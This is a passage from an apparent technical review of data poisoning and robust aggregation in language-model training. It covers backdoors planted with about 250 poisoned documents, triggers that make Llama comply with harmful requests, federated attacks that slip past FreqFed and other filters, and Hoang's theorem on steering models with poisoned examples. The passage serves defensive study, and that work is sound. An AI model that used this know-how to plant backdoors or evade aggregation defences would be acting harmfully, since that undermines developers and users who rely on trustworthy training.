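A model can acquire a backdoor even when every average is exact. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, using language models trained centrally on text that included a few poisoned documents. The training program computed every gradient correctly from that text.

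The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. With three random seeds per configuration, they trained 72 models in total. They compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) of the models' output with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

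At every model size, 250 documents were enough, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. One hundred documents were not enough. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. Even if the backdoor changed the loss on each of those tokens by 10, the average training loss would change by only 0.000016. Robust statistics measures an adversary by its share ε of the data, but for these backdoors the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share.

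Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a finished chat model, on data meant to make it comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples were needed. The model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

In another test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. Souly and colleagues studied only simple behaviours and did not test whether backdoors from initial training survive the safety training that developers usually apply afterwards.

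The study also doesn't show how a robust aggregator would handle such data. If one client held all the poisoned documents, its gradients might stand out, but if many honest clients each held a few, there might be no outlier to remove.

### Robust aggregation in language-model fine-tuning

In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) tested the case where honest clients unknowingly hold poisoned data. Ten clients fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter language models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to answer questions. They trained only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model. When 10 percent of the clients' data was poisoned, the attack success rate was between 93 and 99.5 percent. With 2 percent poisoned, it was still above 70 percent, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly.

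Zhao and colleagues explain this as an accumulation of small errors, since the poisoned examples push every affected client's update in the same direction. They compared the strength of the combined update along that direction with its strength in all other directions. The ratio rose quickly, peaked and then declined, because the gradients from poisoned examples shrink once the model has learned the backdoor. After that, the affected clients' updates resemble everyone else's, so a filter switched on late in training would have little to detect. The researchers could measure the ratio only because they knew which clients held poisoned data, which a server would not know.

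They also tested three defences while varying the share of affected clients. Krum and FreqFed, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in the updates, kept the success rate near zero when fewer than half of the clients held poisoned data. Accuracy fell by 1 to 2 percentage points. A third method, which adds synthetic updates before robust aggregation, did not prevent the backdoor. Once more than half of the clients held poisoned data, all three failed. This is expected, because the mean that an aggregator estimates then contains the backdoor signal too. The abstract calls the defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat, but for Krum and FreqFed the results support that only when most clients are affected.

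Deliberate attackers did better against FreqFed in experiments by Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*. Ten clients, up to four of them malicious, fine-tuned three models with about 7 billion parameters for 20 rounds. The table shows how often Llama 2 produced the negative answers that the attackers wanted after a trigger. Each range covers five known types of backdoor.

| Aggregation | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
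|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0–3% | 44–92% |
| FLAME, an earlier defence | 0–5% | 49–88% |
| FreqFed | 0–6% | 53–94% |
| FedGraph | 0% | 0% |

Someone who tested the first three models only on ordinary inputs would have noticed almost nothing.

FedGraph, the researchers' own method, relies on malicious clients' updates being more alike than honest clients' updates, because malicious clients share a goal while honest clients have different data. The server measures the angle between every two clients' updates and links clients whose updates point in nearly the same direction. It then groups clients by their position in this network and ignores those outside the majority group. A spectral filter relies on a similar pattern, but the comparison did not include one.

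Chen, Xu and colleagues claim that FedGraph consistently keeps attack success below 10 percent. Their results include exceptions, such as a 21 percent success rate in one test where the attackers tried to make Llama 2 comply with harmful requests.

The two studies differ in too many ways to show why FreqFed succeeded in one set of experiments and failed in the other. Zhao and colleagues assumed that clients follow the protocol and gave them similar data. In the FedGraph experiments, attackers controlled what they sent, and data varied among honest clients. The studies also used different adapters and numbers of rounds.

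RandEigen, the filter by Lee and colleagues that reduced a backdoor's success against BERT, has since been tested on a much fainter signal. In *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025) let some clients train on watermarked text, which has a slight statistical preference for certain words. The watermark lets data owners show later that someone trained a model on their text, and in this scenario the server wants to erase that evidence. Although the watermark is not an attack, the experiment also shows whether a small bias shared by a few clients survives aggregation.

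Thirty clients fine-tuned language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. With two watermarking clients, plain averaging left a clear trace in the largest model on ordinary web text. Such a strong trace would arise by chance about 2 times in 100 million. With RandEigen, the corresponding probability was 0.61, so there was no detectable trace. The model's loss on test data was 2.8024 with plain averaging and 2.8026 with RandEigen, too close to indicate which version carried the trace. Across all the comparisons, RandEigen raised the loss by at most 0.34 percent.

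About half of the clients that RandEigen removed had no watermark. This did little harm because all clients' data came from the same distribution. The difference between machine-generated and natural text also helped the filter. When every client used text generated by the same model, about 22 percent of the clients with a weak watermark passed the filter, compared with 1 percent of those with a stronger one. Even then, Huang and colleagues could not detect the watermark in the finished model.

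These experiments suggest that robust aggregation can stop a small bias from accumulating if the affected clients are a minority and honest clients are similar enough for the bias to stand out. No convergence theorem guarantees this, and the FedGraph results show that some defences fail even when attackers are a minority.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

In most of these federated experiments, between 7 and 40 percent of the clients were malicious or affected. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that such shares are unrealistic for networks of phones. Google's keyboard app had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25 percent of the clients would control about 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested much smaller shares on three classification tasks and measured the accuracy of models trained with the plain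 average.

| Task | No attack | Poisoned data from 0.1% of clients | False updates from 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They concluded that even the plain average is highly robust in practice. That seems fair for poisoned data, but losing ten percentage points of accuracy when one client in 10,000 is malicious is not negligible. With robust rules, accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point even when 1 percent of clients were malicious, and simply clipping long updates worked as well as more elaborate methods.

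Selecting clients at random also slows the accumulation of error. If 0.1 percent of enrolled clients are malicious and the server draws 100 per round, about nine rounds in ten include no malicious clients.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, extended this criticism to backdoors and to text and tabular data. They argue that realistic tests should select clients at random, make only 1 to 10 percent of them malicious, and deny attackers access to honest clients' updates. Attacks on a plain average became less stable under these conditions and depended more on the dataset. Several became ineffective or visibly lowered ordinary accuracy. Because a backdoor can appear and disappear during training, they recommend averaging its success rate over the last tenth of the rounds instead of reporting only the final round's rate.

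A survey of 14 software platforms for federated training lists no protection against false updates for 11 of them. The plain average is therefore still the usual choice, so its weaknesses matter in practice.

One of their calculations makes random selection look more protective than it is. They put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at 1 in 100,000 when the server selects a tenth of the clients each round, but that is the chance of selecting one particular client five times in a row. If ten of a hundred clients are malicious, at least one is selected in about two thirds of the rounds, and the chance of this happening in five consecutive rounds is about 13 percent. Small biases can also accumulate over rounds that are not consecutive.

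Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, reached the opposite conclusion, that federated systems are much less secure than people believed. Their attackers share a goal but do not communicate, see other clients' updates or know the server's defence, yet the attack got past eight defences across six datasets. This answers the objection that attackers would need unrealistic knowledge, but not the objection about numbers, because an attacker still has to control enough clients.

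Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the attacker's aim. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks on overall accuracy. A successful backdoor attack leaves accuracy almost unchanged, so it would count as a failure by their measure. Their finding that small shares of poisoned data do little harm is therefore compatible with the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents can create a backdoor.

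The argument about 250 million phones does not apply when ten organisations fine-tune a language model together and all take part in every round, because one compromised organisation is then 10 percent of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider false updates unlikely in this setting, since the participants are bound by contracts and professionals maintain their software. They also found that poisoned data had no effect on overall accuracy in this setting, even with the plain average. But an honest organisation under contract can still use poisoned text from the web, and in experiments by Zhao and colleagues such data produced backdoors without any malicious client.

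### When the plain average does better

If clients only mislabel their data, a robust aggregator can be worse than no defence. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, give an example of such mislabelling, in which users mark spam as legitimate to mislead an organisation's spam filter.

Let ε be the share of such clients, and suppose that each of their gradients is within A of the honest mean. The plain average gives them a total weight of ε, so its error is at most εA. This bound is useless against Byzantine clients, who can make A as large as they like.

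False labels have a more limited effect. In a linear classifier that assigns a probability to each class, the gradient for an example is the input multiplied by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. Changing the label changes this difference by only a limited amount. In the earlier case of linear regression, a single false example could produce any gradient because the attacker could choose any input and any number as its label.

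The error of a robust aggregator depends on how much honest clients differ. Let ξ be the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean. Ignoring constants, Peng and colleagues prove that the plateau in the squared gradient is at most

ε²A² for the plain average, and ε²ξ²/(1 − 2ε)² for the trimmed mean

If honest clients' data differ so much that ξ is about as large as A, the two bounds are similar for small ε, but with 40 percent of clients mislabelling their data, the trimmed mean's bound is 25 times as large as the plain average's. Peng and colleagues show that no method that treats all clients alike can do better than order ε² times the smaller of A² and ξ². The plain average is therefore optimal up to a constant factor when A is no larger than ξ.

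The earlier list of ninety zeros and ten ones shows how this can happen. An (f, κ)-robust aggregator has to return 0, which gives an error of 0.111 if the ten ones are honest. The plain average returns 0.1, which gives an error of 0.1 if the ones are false and 0.011 if they are honest. Its worst error is therefore slightly smaller than the robust aggregator's.

The factor ε² is consistent with the earlier lower bound on κ, which is of order ε. That bound applies to squared error relative to the variance, and in this example the variance of the honest group is only an eighth of the squared largest distance.

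Peng and colleagues tested the theory with ten clients, one of which mislabelled its data. For a linear classifier, the plain average was clearly the least accurate rule when all clients had similar sets of handwritten digits, but the most accurate when each client held only one digit. In the latter case, every rule was still less accurate than training without an attack, and the measured values of A and ξ were close, as the theory requires. The plain average was also the most accurate rule for small neural networks when each client held a single class.

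Clipping creates similar conditions for clients that send false gradients, because it also limits A. This may be why it did well in the tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues. But bounding A limits only the error in each average. In the FedGraph experiments, the plain average left Llama 2's answers almost unchanged when there was no trigger, but it did not stop the backdoors.

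## Do the bounds show that large models cannot be trained robustly?

In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the lower bounds on mean estimation make a compelling case against training large models that are both highly accurate and secure. They do not expect developers to patch the problem later without losing accuracy. Their argument has five premises:

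1. To train a large model, a developer has to average vectors that come from many unverified users.
2. Robust training is no easier than robust mean estimation.
3. The error that no estimator can avoid grows in proportion to the spread of the honest vectors.
4. That spread grows as √d, where d is the number of parameters.
5. Users differ greatly, so collecting more data from each of them does not remove the spread.

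The radius Δ of a ball that contains every honest vector measures their spread. If f of the n clients are Byzantine, no method can guarantee an error below fΔ/(n − f). With one Byzantine client in a thousand, 10¹² parameters and Δ = √d = 10⁶, this lower bound is about 1,000, or about 10⁶ for the squared error. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call one in a thousand an extremely optimistic assumption.

They believe developers need unverified users because there is too little verified text. They estimate that English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words and that all books together have about 10¹³, though many books are unreliable. A billion people who each write 300 words a day produce about 10¹⁵ words in a decade. Half of the training data for Google's Pathways Language Model came from social media conversations, 27 percent from web pages, 13 percent from books and 4 percent from Wikipedia. A developer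 could reduce d by training a smaller model, but they expect this to make the model much less accurate.

### How large is a squared error of a million?

The figure of 10⁶ means little by itself because it depends on the scale of the loss. If a developer divides the loss by 1,000 and multiplies the learning rate by 1,000, gradient descent takes the same steps. But every gradient is 1,000 times shorter, and the unavoidable squared error is 1 instead of 10⁶.

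Whether large models can be trained robustly depends on the size of the error compared with the honest mean gradient. Suppose 1,001 clients, one of them Byzantine, send vectors of length 10⁶ that all lie on one line. The table shows two sets of vectors that the server might receive. In both, the server cannot tell which client is Byzantine, so two honest means are possible.

| Vectors received | Possible honest means | Unavoidable error |
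|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at −10⁶, one at 10⁶ | −1,000,000 or −998,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 at −10⁶, 501 at 10⁶ | 0 or 2,000 | 1,000 |

The first row is the example that proves the bound. In it, the server knows the honest mean to within about 0.1 percent, so a step of suitable length is certain to reduce the honest loss. In the second row, the error is the same, but the server cannot tell whether training is finished. Honest gradients look more like the first row when most clients would benefit from the same change to the model, and more like the second when the remaining changes would help some clients and harm others. Under the bound, training can therefore progress rapidly early on but plateaus later.

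Stopping at that plateau may raise the average loss only slightly. Suppose that training is a mean-estimation problem in which client i has the loss ‖θ − xᵢ‖² and the vectors xᵢ are those in the second row. The lowest possible average loss is then about 10¹², because the clients' vectors differ so much. An error of 1,000 in θ adds 10⁶, or one part in a million. This comparison favors the robust method, because it measures the added loss against a loss that no single model could remove. A model whose average loss rises only slightly can also contain a backdoor.

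Using a single radius to cover every honest vector at every θ can also make robust training look harder than it is. Allouah and colleagues compared two error bounds for a handwritten-digit classifier trained across clients that each held images of only one digit. One bound used a fixed limit on the total variance, and the other let the limit grow with the size of the honest mean gradient. They found that the bound with the fixed limit was so much larger that it was useless in practice.

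### Does the spread grow with the number of parameters?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that Δ grows as √d, without citing a measurement. The assumption holds if the coordinates of a gradient stay about the same size as the model grows. But they may shrink, and a vector with a trillion coordinates of one millionth each has a length of only 1.

In regression, the gradient for one example is the prediction error multiplied by a vector of the prediction's sensitivity to each parameter. The total variance therefore depends on the size of the errors and the length of the sensitivity vectors. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) relates the variance of gradients to the loss in a similar way. The paper expects the sensitivity part to depend only weakly on model size under maximal update parameterisation, which adjusts initial weights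 and learning rates to the width of a network, but this expectation is not a measurement of the variance.

Researchers have measured the spread relative to the mean, which matters more for training. The gradient noise scale is the total variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of their mean. Developers use it to choose how many examples to average in each step. If the noise scale is 1,000, the noise in an average over 1,000 examples is about as long as the mean gradient. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) conjectured that models of different sizes have about the same noise scale when they have the same loss, and confirmed this for an older type of language model.

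In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with modern language models of 22 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 20 billion tokens of web text. If the spread grew as √d while the mean gradient stayed the same length, the noise scale would rise about 45-fold over this range. Instead, it was roughly the same for all sizes at the same loss. If the spread does grow with model size, the mean gradient grows with it, so the relative error that Byzantine clients can cause stays about the same.

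The noise scale rose as the loss fell, reaching between 500,000 and a million tokens by the end of well-tuned runs. Larger models reached higher values, mainly because they achieved lower losses. This supports part of the pessimistic argument, since a more accurate model is harder to improve when some clients are Byzantine. But the difficulty comes from the shrinking mean gradient, not from the number of parameters itself.

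For larger models, *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the noise scale of OLMo, a family of language models with public training data, and compared it with the critical batch size. This is the largest number of examples per step that does not make learning less efficient, and it levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude smaller than that at both 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, so there is no sign that relative spread explodes in the 7-billion-parameter model.

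Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, found that the critical batch size hardly changes when the model grows and the amount of data stays fixed. This is only indirect evidence about gradients, because Merrill and colleagues concluded that the noise scale does not reliably predict the critical batch size.

A noise scale of a million tokens indicates how much text each client would need late in training. If every client averages over m tokens from the same source, the total variance of the clients' vectors is 1,000,000/m times the squared honest mean. An aggregator with robustness coefficient κ guarantees progress if κ · 1,000,000/m is below 1. The last column assumes that users write 300 words a day and that three words make about four tokens.

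| Byzantine share | Aggregator | κ | Tokens needed per client | Writing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Best conceivable | 0.001 | 1,000 | 3 days |
| 5% | Best conceivable | 0.056 | 56,000 | 5 months |
| 5% | Trimmed mean | 0.35 | 350,000 | 2.4 years |

These requirements are demanding for phones but modest for organisations, and they do not depend directly on the number of parameters. They are also rough, because Aach and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and the measured noise scale changed nearly tenfold when they changed the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16.

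The table leaves out real differences between users, because these studies measured how gradients vary between examples, not between users. The noise scale also does not indicate how many directions account for most of the variance. If only a few do, a spectral filter has little advantage over a trimmed mean.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues make a similar argument about privacy. Differential privacy requires that removing one user's data hardly change the result. Ignoring logarithms, they report that the squared error of a private mean is at least of order dΔ²/n², which becomes d²/n² if Δ grows as √d. Accuracy then requires more users than parameters. The robustness bound has no separate factor of d, so its dependence on dimension is much weaker, but it does not shrink as more users join if the Byzantine share stays the same.

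### From the worst case to a particular network

The proof of the second premise uses quadratic losses, so it does not show that training a given language model is hard.

The argument is also weaker when a developer trains on collected text in its own data centre, because an attacker can then supply false text but not false gradients, and the proof that the two are about equally harmful does not cover neural networks. However, Souly and colleagues created backdoors in neural networks with 250 documents, so the lack of an impossibility proof does not make these networks safe.

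### Disagreement, fake accounts and harmful text

The case for pessimism is strongest where users really disagree, because more data does not help there. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the examples of completing "Republicans are", "vaccines are" and "the greatest of all time tennis player is", where some users want Roger Federer and others Serena Williams. Even writing style differs so much between users that researchers can often identify the author of an anonymous message.

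Disagreement among honest clients makes attackers harder to detect. A Byzantine client that promotes a false claim about vaccines may look just like an honest client whose user believes it. When it does, the server cannot reject the attacker without also rejecting the honest client. Training separate models for different users would reduce this conflict, but a developer who wants one model for everyone has to choose between the users' conflicting answers.

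The proportion of attackers could also be far larger than one in a thousand. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. If 10 percent of clients are Byzantine instead of 0.1 percent, the unavoidable squared error in their calculation rises about 12,000-fold, to 1.2 × 10¹⁰. The error is then 11 percent of the radius, which is no longer negligible. They add that generative AI makes it cheaper to run fake accounts, so even the assumption of an honest majority may fail.

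The Facebook figure counts accounts that the company caught and removed, so it does not give the Byzantine share in a training run. Shejwalkar and colleagues' objection that an attacker would need millions of phones still applies to federated training on phones, but not to text from social media, where one person with one computer can run many accounts. The realistic share therefore depends on how a developer collects its data, and an estimate for phone keyboards is weak evidence about the share in web text.

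Even a perfect aggregator would not remove all harmful text, because the honest mean includes some of it. Honest users also write hate speech, bully others and repeat misinformation, and propaganda campaigns deliberately encourage them to do so. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that an algorithm that resists poisoning is not necessarily safe to deploy. They question whether models should imitate what people have written, and propose that people first decide together which texts a model should repeat.

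El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that developers can reduce harm after training by fine-tuning a model on reliable data, but they say this offers little guarantee for unexpected inputs. Testing can't cover all of those inputs either. They note that 15 percent of each day's Google searches have never been made before.

### Hoang's theorem

Limiting the error in each average does not necessarily limit how far an attacker can move the finished model. In *The poison of dimensionality*, Hoang (2024) proves that it provides no such limit for two simple kinds of model. Hoang also co-authored El-Mhamdi's impossibility paper.

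The theorem covers linear and logistic regression with D parameters, trained on H honest and P poisoned examples. The server computes a gradient for each example and combines the gradients with a geometric median or by clipping and averaging. The inputs of the honest examples are independent random vectors with no preferred direction, such as Gaussian vectors with the same variance in every direction. The attacker can choose both the inputs and the labels of the poisoned examples. Suppose that D is at least 1,024, that H is at least 6,272 · D · ln D, and that

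D ≥ 169 · H²/P²

The attacker can then choose any parameter vector α as a target. With probability at least 1 − 2/D, there are P poisoned examples that make the aggregated gradient zero at α, so training stops if it reaches α.

With one poisoned example for every hundred honest ones, the threshold is about 1.7 million parameters. At that size, the condition on H, the number of honest examples, requires about 150 billion of them. For smaller datasets, Hoang instead requires P, the number of poisoned examples, to be at least 728 · √(H · ln D), where D is the number of parameters. With a trillion honest examples and a trillion parameters, about 3.8 billion poisoned examples (0.4 percent) are enough.

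To attack the geometric median in linear regression, the attacker draws inputs from the same distribution as the honest ones and labels each with the prediction that α would make. These examples have no prediction error at α, so their gradients there are zero. The geometric median stays at zero unless the sum of the honest gradients, each scaled to length 1, has length greater than P.

In high dimensions, the honest gradients mostly cancel because each one points along its own random input, which is almost perpendicular to the direction in which the parameters should move. Hoang shows that their average has a length of at most 12/√D. With 4 million parameters this is 0.006, so the gradients of every thousand honest examples sum to a length of at most 6, which seven poisoned examples can offset. In general, the argument requires P ≥ 12H/√D, or equivalently D ≥ 144 · H²/P². The theorem uses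 169 instead of 144 to allow for chance variation. The dataset has to be large because the sum of H random unit vectors has a length of about √H even if they have no common direction.

This adds to the bound on mean estimation in two ways. The attacker can make training stop at any model, however far from the right one, even though the server limits the error in every average. The attack can also work when all the honest labels come from the same true parameters, because random differences between the honest inputs are enough for it to succeed.

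The theorem is consistent with the convergence guarantees, which cover almost no poisoning in this setting. With Gaussian inputs and exact labels, the total variance of the single-example gradients is D + 1 times the squared length of their mean. The heterogeneity condition therefore holds with G = 0 and B² = D + 1, so the breakdown point 1/(2 + B²) from Allouah and colleagues is 1/(D + 3). For 1.7 million parameters, general guarantees fail when one example in 1.7 million is poisoned. Hoang's attack needs about one in a hundred, but it works on ordinary random data, while the breakdown proof uses specially constructed losses.

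The theorem shows that a false stopping point exists, but not that training will reach it. If the labels are exact and the gradients are combined with a geometric median, the true parameters are also a stopping point, because the honest gradients are all zero there and outnumber the poisoned ones. Where training ends then depends on where it starts and the path it takes. A penalty on large parameters can also rule out targets that are very far away.

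Hoang tested other aggregators by experiment. In linear regression with 5,000 honest examples, two false gradients were enough to seriously damage training with a trimmed mean. In tests on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the error of a linear classifier first fell and then rose as the number of parameters grew, even though at most 1 percent of the data was poisoned. The best model size shrank as more examples were poisoned. These tests used arbitrary false gradients that pushed the model away from the right answer, a stronger attack than poisoned data with natural-looking inputs.

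For neural networks, Hoang offers only an informal argument. It suggests that the threshold is multiplied by the number of possible outputs, so a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would need 100,000 times as many parameters to reach it. If the server first averages all the data from each source, a similar conjecture multiplies the threshold by the number of examples per source. Hoang expects manipulation to require more parameters in practice, because the gradients of real networks are unlikely to be spread evenly over all directions.

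The measured noise scales support this expectation. In Hoang's setting the noise scale is about D, so it grows with the model, but in the language models of Aach and colleagues it stayed about the same at equal loss. A noise scale of a million can still disrupt training. If each client averages over 10,000 tokens, a typical honest vector is about ten times as long as the honest mean. Byzantine clients that send zero vectors can then hold the geometric median at zero if there is about one of them for every ten honest clients. This estimate assumes honest vectors have similar lengths and all users' text comes from the same source. Under those assumptions, training would stall, but the attackers could not steer it to a model of their choice.

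### Changing the premises

A developer can also try to avoid the bounds by changing the conditions under which they apply, such as the premise that users are unverified. El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend certifying data providers, ideally with a proof of personhood that gives every person exactly one verifiable digital identity. A single attacker could then no longer create thousands of clients. This reduces f, but it does not make honest users more alike or stop them from writing harmful text.

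Certification takes work and excludes data from everyone who can't or won't take part. Verified identities could also make it easier to link people to what they write. How much the loss of data matters depends on what counts as certified. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used, the text of English Wikipedia would be enough for a model of only about 270 million parameters. If a tenth of all books were reliable, those books would be enough for a model of more than 50 billion. Certified text might therefore support larger models than El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest, but someone would have to check ten million books.

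With a small trusted dataset, the server may be able to tell which of two possible groups is honest, so the error may no longer be unavoidable. Suppose the server has the data of k honest users chosen at random. The average of their gradients has an expected squared error of about 1/k times the total variance, while an aggregator without trusted data cannot guarantee an error below f/(n − 2f) times the total variance. If 10 percent of clients are Byzantine, the trusted average's error is below this limit with more than 8 trusted users, but if only 0.1 percent are, the server needs about 1,000.

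The trusted users have to represent all honest users, which is the hard part. If the trusted dataset leaves out a dialect, the server cannot use it to distinguish honest speakers of that dialect from attackers who imitate them. Developers use clients' data because it contains things their own data lack, and a trusted dataset is least useful for checking those things. The benefit of trusted data also depends on how the server uses it. Gaucher and colleagues use it only to reduce the number of communication rounds, and the final error is still of the same order as without it.

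Trusted data also give more power to whoever runs the server. All the bounds assume that the server is honest, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a proof that, under cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest server could plant a backdoor that nobody could feasibly detect.

With redundant computation, a Byzantine client can no longer send any vector it likes. The server gives the same data to several clients and accepts the gradient that most of them return. If 10 percent of clients are Byzantine and work together, they control the majority in 2.8 percent of random groups of three and 0.9 percent of random groups of five. The method requires three or five times as much computation. Clients also have to share their data with one another, which defeats the purpose of federated training on private messages. The method makes more sense for an organisation that spreads its own data over computers it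 doesn't fully trust.

Verifiable computation could avoid this sharing. Each client would attach a cryptographic proof that it computed its gradient correctly from a dataset it had committed to in advance. Producing the proof adds work for every client in every round, and a phone has little computing power to spare. The proof also doesn't show that the data are true, so a Byzantine client could still poison its own dataset. Hoang's attack would pass the check, because it uses correctly computed gradients of falsely labelled examples.
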